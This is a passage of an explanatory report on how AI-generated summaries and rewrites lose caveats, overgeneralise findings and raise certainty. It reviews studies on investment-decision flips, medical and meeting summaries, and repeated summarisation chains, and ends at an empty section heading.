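*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a summary leads to a different decision from the full text. The study used 300 sections of quarterly filings, in which managers discuss their company's results, and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present results and take questions. All came from firms in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, in the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cut each document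 to 20 bullet points, or a little over 4% of its length. At that rate, a ten-page proposal of 5,000 words would shrink to about 200 words, roughly what people get when they ask a chatbot for the main points.

Two other small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, played the investor. Each read either the full document or the summary and gave three probabilities for the share's return over the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text and took the most probable outcome as the decision. A decision flip is a case in which the summary leads to a different decision from the full source. For N documents,

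flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[decision from summary i ≠ decision from source i]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the decisions differ and 0 if they match.

The flip rate misses changes in belief that stop short of changing the decision, so Lee and colleagues also calculated the total variation distance (TVD). If s stands for the probabilities after reading the source and c for those after reading the summary,

TVD = ½ × (|c_bear − s_bear| + |c_neutral − s_neutral| + |c_bull − s_bull|)

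Suppose the source gives probabilities of 25% bear, 40% neutral and 35% bull, and the summary gives 20%, 35% and 45%. The total variation distance (TVD) is ½ × (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.10, and the decision changes from neutral to bull. If the source gives 5%, 15% and 80% and the summary gives 10%, 30% and 60%, the TVD is 0.20, but the decision stays at bull. A modest change in belief can therefore change the decision when the top two outcomes are almost equally likely.

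The table gives flip rates averaged across the two decision models. The last three rows are attempts at a remedy.

| What the decision model read | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full source again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Two models' plain summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written to keep qualifiers | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| The better of two such summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% |

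The first row shows how often the decision models change their decision when they reread the same text. Subtracting that rate from the rate for the plain summary leaves about 24 percentage points, so the plain summary changed the decision for roughly one filing in four. The average TVD for filings rose from 0.050 on rereading to 0.153 with the plain summary.

Lee and colleagues also compared plain summaries from four models, and all four produced a flip rate more than double that of rereading. Some models made a given company look better, while others made it look worse. Any two models' summaries of the same document led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Two managers who paste the same report into different assistants could well come away with different views of it, and neither would have reason to suspect the summary.

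### What the summaries had dropped

To see what was missing, Lee and colleagues had a model split each filing into single facts and label each one as a headline, context or boilerplate. Context facts are what this report calls qualifiers, such as a comparison with last year or a warning that a gain won't recur. They made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. At those rates, a list of 20 single-fact bullets would include about two context facts instead of five. If the summaries had dropped only boilerplate, the share of context facts would have risen above 25%.

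The instructions probably made this worse. The plain prompt required the 20 most material facts, with exactly one per bullet, so a bullet such as "sales rose 12%, mostly from an acquisition" broke the rules. Ordinary summary requests don't have this restriction, so the resulting summaries may keep more context.

Lee and colleagues then took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added the missing context facts and had the decision model read them again. For filings, this restored the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts restored it in 16 to 19%, so the extra length can't explain the whole effect. The gap was narrower for earnings calls, where the missing facts restored the decision in 33% of cases and the boilerplate or random facts in 19 to 27%.

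This is decent evidence that lost qualifiers cause some of the flips, but it leaves many unexplained. Nearly two thirds of the flips on filings remained after the repair. Earnings calls are shorter and their summaries kept most of the context, but almost a quarter of those decisions still flipped. The labels are also slightly biased towards the hypothesis. The labelling prompt defined context partly by whether removing the fact would change how the decision model read a headline, so it's not very surprising that restoring such facts changed some decisions.

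### Asking for qualifiers and checking rival summaries

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Lee and colleagues asked for the same 20 bullets, but told the summariser to keep any comparison or caveat that gave a point its meaning. Flips fell from 31.5% to 21.2% on filings, but by less than three percentage points on earnings calls, a change that was not statistically significant.

But besides the request for qualifiers, the new prompt included a statement that a decision model would make a bear, neutral or bull judgment from the bullets alone, and an instruction that the summary should lead to the same judgment as the source. An office worker can easily add a line like "The director will use this to choose a seal supplier" when they know what decision the summary is for, but not when the summary will be filed for general use.

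In the more elaborate remedy, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each summarized the source using the improved prompt. An AI agent then looked for points where the summaries disagreed, searched the source for the relevant words and read short passages around them. It had to make at least four checks before choosing the summary that overclaimed less. The agent was not allowed to rewrite anything because its edits in early trials tended to make the summaries less faithful.

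One check used two summaries of an earnings call by the defence company Lockheed Martin. On the call, management said it couldn't yet put a number on the opportunity from Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, and warned that older programmes might still cause losses. One summary called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning. The other kept both qualifications, and the agent chose it. Gemini made a neutral decision when given either the full transcript or the chosen summary, but a bullish one when given the rejected summary.

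The audit reduced flips to 19.5% for filings and 19.9% for calls. Its advantage over the improved prompt alone was not statistically significant, so the prompt alone would give most users nearly all of the benefit. Picking one of the two summaries at random did worse than the audit by about two points on filings and four on calls, but only the difference on calls was significant. The audit costs only about 3 cents a filing, compared with 2.2 cents for a plain summary, so a firm that reuses the same summary many times might still want it.

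Longer summaries help only partly. Lee and colleagues varied the summary length from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents. Longer summaries kept beliefs closer to those formed from the full source, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but even at 40 the flip rate was well above that of rereading.

A flip isn't necessarily a mistake, because the decision based on the full text could be wrong. Lee and colleagues have some evidence from a commercial product that forecasts share returns, where they measured the correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of shares in the next quarter. With audited summaries, the correlation was 8.3% higher than with the full documents and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries, which implies that plain summaries did about 12.5% worse than the full documents. The audited summaries may have helped by removing distractions. The researchers give only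 relative changes, and correlations of this kind are usually small, so the practical difference is hard to judge.

The bigger limitation is that the investors making these decisions were small models instead of people. The models were instructed to ignore the share price and any other background knowledge about the company. A human analyst would use that knowledge and might notice that a caveat was missing, but might also be tired or in a hurry, so human readers could do better or worse than the models did.

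### Human buyers and summarised reviews

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 70 participants read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy the product. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, participants said yes in 84% of cases after reading a summary, compared with 52% after reading an original review. The paper's abstract describes this as people being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 62%.

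The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a badly skewed summary can change what people say they would buy, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an average summary. Across all the models and texts they tested, the summary's tone differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

Those changes went both ways. In an earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), the transition rates for Amazon reviews summarised by GPT-3.5-turbo add up to 7.9% of summaries that were more positive than the review and 8.1% that were more negative. If ordinary summaries behave like these, the errors would partly cancel out across many buyers, but not for a company making one large purchase.

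Another model judged the tone of the review and summary, and its ratings are debatable. One reviewer called a tablet fun and useful but complained about its storage and battery, and returned it. The summary kept the complaints and the return but cut most of the praise, including "I still really enjoy it most of the time". The judge rated the review neutral and the summary negative. Many shoppers would think the summary was about right, since the reviewer returned the tablet.

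Alessa and colleagues also found that 10.12% of summaries drew noticeably more on the beginning of the text. Office reports often state their limitations at the end, so summaries like these could miss them. The models tested were small or old even at the time, and a current assistant may cover the text more evenly.

### Research findings that become too general

A summary can also mislead by dropping the limits of a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it applied a result to a whole category of people or things without specifying how many, put a past result in the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

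In one abstract, two specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The Llama 3.3 summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the placebo, the doses and the 26 weeks, all of which a doctor would want to know about.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries had one, first with a simple request and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

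| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee's most quoted result, which subtracts the 20 originals, is that the first three models overgeneralised in 26 to 73% of cases. None of the three Claude models they tested differed significantly from the abstracts. Asking for accuracy increased overgeneralisation in every model given the request except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to telling people not to think of a pink elephant. Another possible explanation is that "don't be inaccurate" gives a model nothing specific to do. Lee and colleagues got better results with a prompt that named the things to keep, though they used newer models and a different task.

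Temperature controls how random a model's wording is. Lowering it from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but users of ordinary chat apps usually can't change this setting.

Human experts did better when Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 full medical articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which specialists write for other doctors. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries. The difference in frequency is smaller. For example, if 30% of the human summaries had such a conclusion, about 68% of the AI summaries would, or a little over twice as many.

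Their definition is strict, and it counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a broader claim. Many readers would see no difference there, whereas losing the 26 weeks could change a prescription. The results also date from March 2025 at the latest, and the models have been replaced since. (Rewriting can also make a claim sound more certain, which is a separate change from making it broader.)

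### Meetings and medical notes

The closest evidence to ordinary office work comes from Cisco, whose Webex software summarises meetings. Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, tested three OpenAI models on 114 meetings, 22 of them internal company meetings. For each meeting, other models listed the points and decisions a summary should contain, and people reviewed the lists for the company meetings. The researchers measured coverage, the share of listed items that a summary mentioned, and completeness, the share of those items that kept enough detail.

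They illustrate the difference with a committee that approves an extension through June 2026. A summary that reports the approval but omits the date covers the item without capturing it fully. A colleague who missed the meeting would learn that there was more time, but not how much.

On the company meetings, GPT-5.1 scored 95.7% for coverage and 88.9% for completeness. Each meeting had about 36 listed items, so a typical summary would leave out one or two and mention about four more without enough detail. The older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini would leave out about six. Even with GPT-5.1, a user who reads one summary a day will regularly see several items that lack detail, although many of them won't matter.

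The same summaries scored only about 70% for accuracy, but the judges checked claims against the list rather than the transcript, so a true statement missing from the list could count as wrong. The score was lowest, at 42 to 47%, for White House press briefings, where the summaries made about 1.4 claims for every item on the list, a pattern consistent with the lists being too short.

Zhong and colleagues also report that, over two months, the share of positive ratings Webex users gave meeting notes rose from about 69% to 81%, while complaints about poor structure or missing detail fell from just over 20% to below 10%. The product seems to have improved. But users can only complain about a missing detail if they know it came up, which is harder for those who missed the meeting and most need the summary.

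Medicine has the most detailed audits, because many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. AI reviewers checked the 565 resulting notes against the transcripts and found at least one failure serious enough to count in 31.3% of them. Clinicians who checked samples of these findings without knowing the reviewers' verdicts agreed with 32 out of 33.

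Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. In one case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note kept the advice but left out the diagnosis, so the next doctor would see a plan with no reason for it. Only one of the three products dropped diagnoses this way, and it did so in both of its note formats. This suggests that the template caused the omissions and that the supplier could fix it.

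In earlier audits, according to Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors. They argue that reviewing standards could account for much of the disagreement between audits. When they kept the reviewing model and evidence the same but replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of suspected errors that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. Omissions seem especially open to this problem, since a reviewer must first decide what the note should have contained. An employer comparing products on their error rates therefore needs to know how each supplier counted errors.

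### Published error rates

The error rates that suppliers and journalists usually quote for AI summaries measure hallucination, which is how often a summary contains something the source doesn't support. The AI company Vectara runs a well-known leaderboard of these rates, based on models' summaries of articles from a private collection. *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post by Intelligibberish, gives the leaderboard's March 2026 rates as 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The fact-checking site Lenz quotes 5.5% for GPT-5.4-mini that month. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

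Rates from different tests can't be read as a trend. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a rate of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on FaithJudge, a related test. A newer Gemini model scored 10.4% on Vectara's leaderboard, but Vectara had deliberately made its new collection harder, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Gemini got worse.

GPT-5.4-mini, which had the 5.5% hallucination rate, also wrote plain summaries that flipped 31.5% of decisions on filings. The two tests used different documents, so one percentage can't be subtracted from the other. But a manager who saw only the 5.5% might conclude that about 95% of the model's summaries were safe to act on, and the decision test doesn't support that. A hallucination score doesn't count omissions, so a summary containing only one true sentence would score perfectly.

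A model that rarely hallucinates can still omit information often. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 long answers, but both left things out. The larger models omitted slightly more than the smaller ones, which made a few false statements.

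In the most recent broad comparison, skilled people still wrote better summaries than AI models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five collections of texts. Human judges, who didn't know which was which, ranked the human summary above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time. They also rated the human summaries as more informative and more faithful, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, even though these were shorter.

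The judges did find GPT-5.4's and Claude's summaries more coherent than the human writers'. This is a problem for a busy reader, who can quickly see whether a summary flows but has to open the source to learn what it left out. But few offices have a skilled writer to summarise each report. Without an AI summary, the operations director would more likely skim the report for three minutes, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

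## How cautious claims become firm ones in rewriting

A rewrite can keep every fact in a report and still mislead readers about how strong the evidence is. Suppose the engineer who tested the seals writes, "The change of seal may explain the leaks," and a model rewrites this as, "The change of seal caused the leaks." The seals did leak and the supplier did change them, but the rewrite presents a possible cause as an established one.

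Rewriting "may" as "caused" can change what the director should do. Suppose going back to the old seal costs $20,000 and would prevent $30,000 of leaks if the new seal is to blame. If the director takes "may" to mean a 40% chance, the expected saving is 0.4 × $30,000 = $12,000, which is less than the cost. If the director reads "caused" instead and takes it to mean 95%, the expected saving is $28,500, which justifies ordering the old seal.

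Writers weaken a claim with hedges such as "may", "possibly" and "likely". Their choice of verb also signals certainty, since "suggest" leaves room for doubt that "show" mostly removes. They use attributions such as "according to the supplier" to show whose word readers are relying on. None of these words adds anything about the seals themselves, so they are easy to mistake for padding.

### Measuring a change in certainty

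Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call this kind of change certainty distortion. In one of their examples, a chest X-ray report describes extra empty space behind the breastbone and gives chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung condition, as one possible explanation among others. When the model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the sentence, it attributed the space to COPD. A doctor relying on the paraphrase might start treating the patient for COPD too soon.

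If c(x) is the certainty that a text expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change between a source and its rewrite is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

The distortion rate is the share of rewrites in which δ isn't zero, however small the change. It is the sum of an upward share, where δ > 0, and a downward share, where δ < 0.

Belem and colleagues estimated the direction of the change by having GPT-5.4-mini compare the two texts without being told which was the source. The model rated one text as slightly or clearly more confident, or reported no clear difference. It compared each pair in both orders, and if it rated a different text as more confident each time, the pair counted as unchanged.

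To check GPT-5.4-mini as a judge, the researchers had 129 people rate pairs from a set of 240. The raters often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's ratings correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual's. The model is therefore a better guide to the average reader than one randomly chosen person would be, although one person is a weak guide.

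The judge also sometimes reports a change in certainty where there is none. In a preliminary test, a version of it did this for 13 of 100 pairs that should have been equally certain, and nine of the 13 were reported as increases. Some of the distortion in the main results is probably noise, and that noise may be skewed toward increases in certainty.

### What one rewrite does

The main experiment used 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them selected for uncertain wording. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times* and put the X-ray sentences into simpler language for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that changed the certainty of the source.

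| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

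The news task shows that writing in a particular style can make claims sound more certain. One source sentence said that studies "provide evidence" that growth factors could help amputation wounds regenerate. GPT-5.4-nano kept that phrase, but Claude, Gemini and Qwen all wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" the effect, as science news often does. When the judge compared the same set of findings with news texts that people had written about them, however, it found distortion in only 23.9%. This isn't a fair comparison, because the journalists may have had other information and different aims, but it suggests that the models did more than copy the habits of the average journalist.

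Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific findings, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the X-ray sentences. A very cautious sentence has more room to become firmer, so Belem and colleagues also compared the most and least certain quarters of the scientific findings. All the models except GPT-5.4-nano raised certainty in 50 to 75% of the least certain sentences and lowered it in 20 to 50% of the most certain ones.

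Shortening explains only part of the increase in certainty. Cutting a hedge saves words, but several models still raised certainty in about half of their news rewrites that were within one word of the source's length.

Most of these changes were slight. When Belem and colleagues counted only news rewrites in which one text was clearly more certain, the rate fell from 44–75% to 4.3–15.6%. The lower range is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether to trust a rewritten report. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which readers consistently ranked "can cause" above phrases such as "may cause" and "linked to", but didn't consistently rank the weaker phrases against each other. Replacing "may" with "could" therefore probably does no harm, however a judge rates the change.

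Larger models still changed the certainty of claims, but they didn't always raise it. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of its news rewrites, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Haiku. GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4-nano, but raised certainty in only 15.1%, so it must have lowered it in 31.0%. On X-ray paraphrases, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in 2.8%. The direction seems to depend on the model and the task, so a company can't assume that its own assistant errs towards confidence.

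Rates were lower for whole documents, which are closer to office work. When the five original models paraphrased or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15 to 25% of the claims that the judge could match to the source. They raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For 800 full sets of X-ray findings, the rate of change was 2 to 5%. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they haven't checked the document judge against human ratings.

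### What repetition adds

Next, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, creating a summary chain in which each version comes from the previous one, not the source. On the scientific findings, most of the distortion appeared after the first rewrite, and the rate then levelled off. On the X-ray sentences, increases in certainty kept accumulating. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised certainty in 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five, while decreases stayed roughly flat.

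The wording became firmer in stages. In one case, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Someone who compared only the last two versions would see a small change and would not know that the radiologist had written "could".

If each rewrite had an independent 20% chance of making a sentence firmer, and no sentence softened again, 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of sentences would be firmer after five rewrites. The actual figure was 40%, so probably either some sentences are much less likely to change than others or some changes reverse. Belem and colleagues think the X-ray sentences may keep changing because they contain more hedges that can be removed, with 4.84 uncertainty markers per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. That fits the results, but the two sets differ in many other ways.

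*The Broken Telephone Changes Tone* (2026) put 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back, using 17 combinations of languages, models and chain designs. Hedges declined, while factive markers (words such as "reveal", which treat a claim as true) became more common. These results agree with those of Belem and colleagues. Evidential markers, which indicate the basis for a claim, also increased, but their effect is less clear because an added "according to police" could make a reader more cautious. The researchers conclude only that tentative claims may read as more certain, and word counts alone could not support a much stronger conclusion.

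Translating a sentence into another language and back once may do little damage with the best current models. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a search for sentences that would be hard to translate this way, with 133 candidates and seven languages from Czech to Kinyarwanda. Modal force, the difference between words such as "may" and "must", survived almost perfectly. But translators have to account for every word, while someone paraphrasing is free to choose a new verb.

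Very long chains can also soften confident claims. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners that ranged in confidence from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". They passed each text through 100 successive copies of Gemini 3 Flash, each instructed to pass on the important parts, and repeated this 100 times per text. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and ended close to 4.4. Cautious texts rose by up to 1.78 points, and assertive texts fell by up to 2.60.

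Softening "mathematical fact" is an improvement when the subject is sweeteners. But if strong and weak findings all end up in the same moderately confident tone, the reader can no longer tell them apart. An engineer's guess about the seals and a result from 400 tests would sound equally solid. (Such chains also lose many of the facts, a separate problem.)

### Prompts and settings

Belem and colleagues tried to reduce distortion by instructing the model to preserve the meaning, to preserve the degree of certainty and not to hallucinate. With all three instructions, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

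The request to preserve certainty removed most of the upward bias, leaving upward and downward changes about equally common. This would help someone who reads hundreds of rewritten claims and cares about the average. It would help a director with a single claim about a seal less, because there is still a roughly 40% chance that the wording has shifted in some direction, though usually only slightly.

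Setting the temperature to zero, which makes output less random, increased the distortions of certainty it was meant to reduce. Most of the additional changes made claims sound more certain. By contrast, the same setting made medical summaries less likely to overgeneralise in the tests described earlier, and *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that controlling the temperature and restricting the prompt limited the distortion of information in translation chains. A low temperature may keep a model closer to the facts while making it more likely to choose the standard, confident phrasing. An organisation that changes this setting to fix one kind of error should check for the other.

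### How people compare

People were turning cautious findings into firmer claims long before they had language models. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the papers they described. The study graded causal claims on a seven-step scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks well below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". Among releases about correlational studies, 33% contained a stronger causal claim than the paper did.

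News stories contained exaggerations in 81% of cases when the press release did, and in 18% when it didn't. The journalists may not have checked the paper, much as a manager may not check the report behind a summary.

These percentages don't show whether people or models are worse, because Sumner and colleagues counted only stronger causal claims, while Belem and colleagues counted any detectable change in confidence. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences and instructions, which Belem and colleagues leave to future work.

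Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, tested something closer to office gossip. Participants heard a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on, with a bonus for doing so faithfully. The forecasts varied in direction and in how reliable they sounded. When other people listened to the messages, their beliefs reflected 34% less of the variation in the forecast itself than the beliefs of people who heard the originals, and 91% less of the variation in its reliability. Weak forecasts came to sound stronger and strong ones weaker, much as in the sweetener chains. (In another version of the paper, Graeber and colleagues describe the loss of reliability more loosely, as over twice that of the claim.)

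When asked, the speakers could recall how reliable the forecast was, but its reliability didn't come to mind while they were talking. An on-screen reminder to pass on both the forecast and its reliability eliminated the difference in how much of each was lost. People may therefore respond better than models to a simple instruction, although the two experiments measured different things.

If AI is making writing firmer on a large scale, hedges should have become rarer in published text. In *SciZoom*, Jang, Lee and Choi (2026) found that hedging fell by 23% across 44,946 machine-learning papers after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. But AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paper cites an estimate that AI had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. At that share, the modified abstracts would have had to lose practically all their hedges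 to produce the fall on their own. The share may be higher in machine learning and has probably grown since, but human authors may also have become bolder in a crowded field.

Writers sometimes leave out caveats because they expect them to make readers lose interest. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016) combined data on 996 press releases in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* and found no sign that caveats reduced news coverage. The odds that a news story included a caveat were more than nine times as high when the press release had one.

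## What happens when summaries are summarised again and again

An engineer's report on seals may pass through several summaries before it reaches the board. A manager has an AI assistant cut it to one page, a colleague's assistant turns the page into a paragraph of the monthly digest, and another assistant shortens the paragraph to one line in the board papers. Only the first assistant works from the full report. A caveat reaches the board only if every summary keeps it, and if one leaves it out, readers of the later summaries can't tell that it was there.

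### Why a later summary can't restore what an earlier one dropped

If the manager's page doesn't mention that three of forty seals leaked in the cold, an assistant that sees only the page has no way to find out. Information theory has a general rule about this, the data processing inequality. Let X be the report, Y a summary of X, and Z a summary that a model makes from Y alone. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

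where I(X; Y) is the amount of information Y carries about X. In plain words, no amount of rewriting can make the page more informative about the report than it already is. The best a second summary can do is lose nothing.

A model may still add a warning about low temperatures that the page left out, because it learned in training that rubber stiffens in the cold. But it would add the same warning if all forty seals had held, so the warning is not evidence about this test. A board member could easily mistake the warning for a finding.

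The inequality also stops applying as soon as someone opens the report again. *ConCise* (2026), which describes a method for AI systems that research a question over several rounds, uses this theory to compare two ways of keeping notes. A system that rewrites all its notes into a new summary after each round can lose a fact from the first round in any later rewrite. Adding each round's conclusions to the end and never rewriting them keeps them from decaying, but the notes keep getting longer. The comparison assumes that later rounds don't turn up the same fact again, but in an office somebody could mention the leaks at next month's meeting.

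Another problem with a chain is that the early summarisers don't know what the last reader will ask. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, point out that these summarisers must therefore spread their limited space over every likely question. If a summary keeps ten of the report's 200 facts, a reader who needs one of the 200 at random has a 5% chance of finding it there, but would probably get an answer by asking an assistant that has the full report.

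### A simple model of repeated loss

The inequality doesn't show how much detail a chain of summaries loses. For a rough estimate, suppose each summary keeps each detail it receives with probability p, independently of the other details and of earlier steps. The expected share of details left after n summaries is then pⁿ. The table shows the result for a report with 20 caveats and p = 0.6.

| Number of summaries | Caveats left, on average |
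|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 1.6 |

Suppose a report contains 20 caveats and is summarised three times before it reaches the board. If each summary keeps about 60% of the caveats in the text it summarises, the board would see about four. If more careful summaries each keep 90%, about 12 would remain after five summaries, which is about as many as would remain after one summary at the 60% rate.

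The same formula shows why a rolling digest loses old material first. If a team rewrites its digest each month from last month's version, a caveat from January has been summarised five times by May and has an 8% chance of surviving, compared with 60% for a caveat from May.

The economist Oliver Williamson used this kind of compounding loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms can't grow without limit. If each layer of management achieves only a fraction of what the layer above intended, the fractions multiply down the hierarchy. Williamson called the result control loss.

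Part of Williamson's evidence came from experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932). People passed a story or drawing along a line, each reproducing the previous person's version from memory. The stories became shorter and more conventional, and names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few retellings. In one series, a drawing of an owl gradually turned into a cat.

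Researchers do something similar when they cite each other. *Citation Fidelity*, from the University of Michigan's data science institute (MIDAS), describes how a qualified finding about one population can become a universal fact in the papers that cite it. Sociologists have known about this for decades, but their evidence covered only a few hundred citations in a single field.

The simple formula counts only losses, but copying can also add details. In the owl example, once a sketch looked slightly like a cat, the next person presumably drew a better cat. AI models add things too. The formula's assumption of independence is also doubtful. A model that treats the price of the seals as important enough to keep will probably do so again at the next step, so the same prominent details tend to survive together. And if a text settles into a form that models leave unchanged, p rises close to 1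 and the losses stop.

The amount of detail lost also depends on how much shorter each summary is than the one before. A second summary as long as the first can keep all the detail, but a one-line summary for the board has to leave out nearly all of it.

### What a hundred passes removed

Ghafouri and Ferrara, whose texts about sweeteners drifted towards the same level of confidence, also counted facts. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries, marked 26 details such as names, dates, sums and quotations, and ran the article through the same 100-pass chains. The instruction in these chains was to pass on the important parts, which is fairly close to repeated summarising.

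On average, 8.8 details remained at the end. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 passes, and the count then stayed at about nine.

No single value of p, the chance that a detail survives one pass, fits this result. To leave 34% of the details after 100 passes, p would have to be 0.989, which would leave about 21 details after 20 passes. Some kinds of detail were much more likely to survive than others. Half the hedges disappeared in a single pass, while the name of the city survived in every chain.

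A better model would have one group of details that last and another that vanish quickly. Suppose nine of the 26 always survive and the other 17 each have an even chance at every pass. The expected number left after n passes is then

9 + 17 × 0.5ⁿ

which gives 17.5 after one pass, 13.3 after two and 11.1 after three. This is too pessimistic about names, dates and votes, half of which lasted between 7 and 57 passes. But it suggests that an office doesn't need 100 passes to do most of the damage, and that hedges will be among the first things to go.

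But repetition may not be the main cause. The texts shrank from 195 words to about 50 and kept 34% of the details in 26% of the length, so they were denser than the original article. A single 50-word summary would also have dropped most of the details, and Ghafouri and Ferrara don't report how one would have compared. Their result therefore can't separate the harm of repeated summarising from the harm of making the text very short.

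At the end of each chain, the model was asked to present the text to a human reader. As expected, this raised the average number of details only from 8.7 to 8.8, because the model no longer had the source.

That last step did change the tone of other texts. In chains that started with an anxious post about changing jobs, 96% of the texts still read as anxious after 100 passes. After the model rewrote them once more, this time for a human reader, only 27% did, and 55% had become hopeful. An engineer's worried note might similarly lose its urgency when an assistant turns it into a message for the board.

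Other chains showed that a point loses more detail when the text contains other points. One text gave four arguments for and against allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes. The environmental argument kept 34% of its content when it was repeatedly summarised alone, but 14% when it was summarised with the other three. A caveat's chance of surviving therefore depends partly on what else is in the report.

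A text with three views on data privacy retained fewer than one of them on average. All the texts acknowledged a trade-off at the start, but only 59% did at the end. If business documents behave the same way, a paper that sets out three options could reach the board with only one of them. The researchers counted a view as present if at least two of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed views that the model had reworded.

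### What readers noticed

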